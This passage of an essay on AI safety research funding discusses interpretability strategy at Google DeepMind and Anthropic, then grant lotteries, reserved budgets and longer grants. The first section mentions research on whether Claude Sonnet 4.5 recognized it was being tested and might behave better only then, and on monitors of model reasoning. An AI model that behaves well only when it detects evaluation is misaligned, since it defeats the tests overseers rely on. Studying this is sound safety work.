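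Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Neel Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested. Researchers can suppress the internal signals linked to that recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. This helps them tell whether a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network.

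Cammarata thinks full understanding may be within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

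If Cammarata is right, two leading teams reduced their work on full understanding just as it was becoming feasible. Each decision can be reasonable for the company that made it and still leave the field with too little long-term research. Philanthropies could fund that research, where their money would be less likely to displace company funding than it would be in monitoring. Anthropic could publish results that help show whether its choice was effective, such as how many serious incidents its new monitors caught that a reader of the model's written reasoning would have missed.

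### Lotteries and reserved shares

Science funders have tried several ways of supporting work that reviewers find hard to judge. One is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the clearly bad applications, may fund the few they all admire, and choose among the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used lotteries for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and found that 63 percent accepted random selection for these grants, but only 40 percent favored it for other kinds of grants.

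Choosing proposals by lottery gives up whatever skill the reviewers have. In the earlier example, based on how often safety researchers agreed, one reviewer picks the better of two proposals 62 percent of the time. If the better one is worth 10 and the other 6, her choices are worth 8.5 on average, compared with 8 for a coin toss. That difference of about 6 percent could easily disappear if she favored her friends or took months to decide.

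Reviewers do seem to have some skill in other fields. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that those with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents. These are all visible results, so the study cannot show that reviewers recognize valuable work that nobody cites. Its findings still support using lotteries only for applications that reviewers cannot tell apart in quality. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, whose threshold was once 2.9, could draw lots among applications scoring between 2 and 3.5.

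Lotteries don't help people who never apply or whom reviewers reject in the first round. A lottery among proposals with impressive publication lists would still favor publications. To reduce the bias toward visible work, first-round reviewers have to judge only whether a project is competent, safe and aimed at a real problem.

Reserving a share of the budget for speculative work is more direct, but funders must be required to spend it on that work. The US National Science Foundation once let its program officers spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on small exploratory grants without outside review. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander (2013) found that officers spent well under 1 percent of their budgets on these grants, even though some led to important results.

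The people in charge also need to tolerate a run of failures. If Coefficient reserved 5 percent of $1 billion, it could fund ten speculative projects at $5 million each. If each project had a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance that all ten failed would be 60 percent. Over five years and 50 projects, the chance of at least one success would be 92 percent. A board that reviewed the reserve after its first year would probably see only failures and might close it.

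Longer grants are better supported by evidence than lotteries or reserves. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists several years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary federal grants. The institute's scientists produced far more highly cited papers, but also more flops. The institute did not choose them at random, so some of the difference may come from its skill in selecting scientists. An AI safety funder could test this by giving a randomly chosen group of its successful applicants five years of funding instead of one or two, then asking experts which group had found out more.
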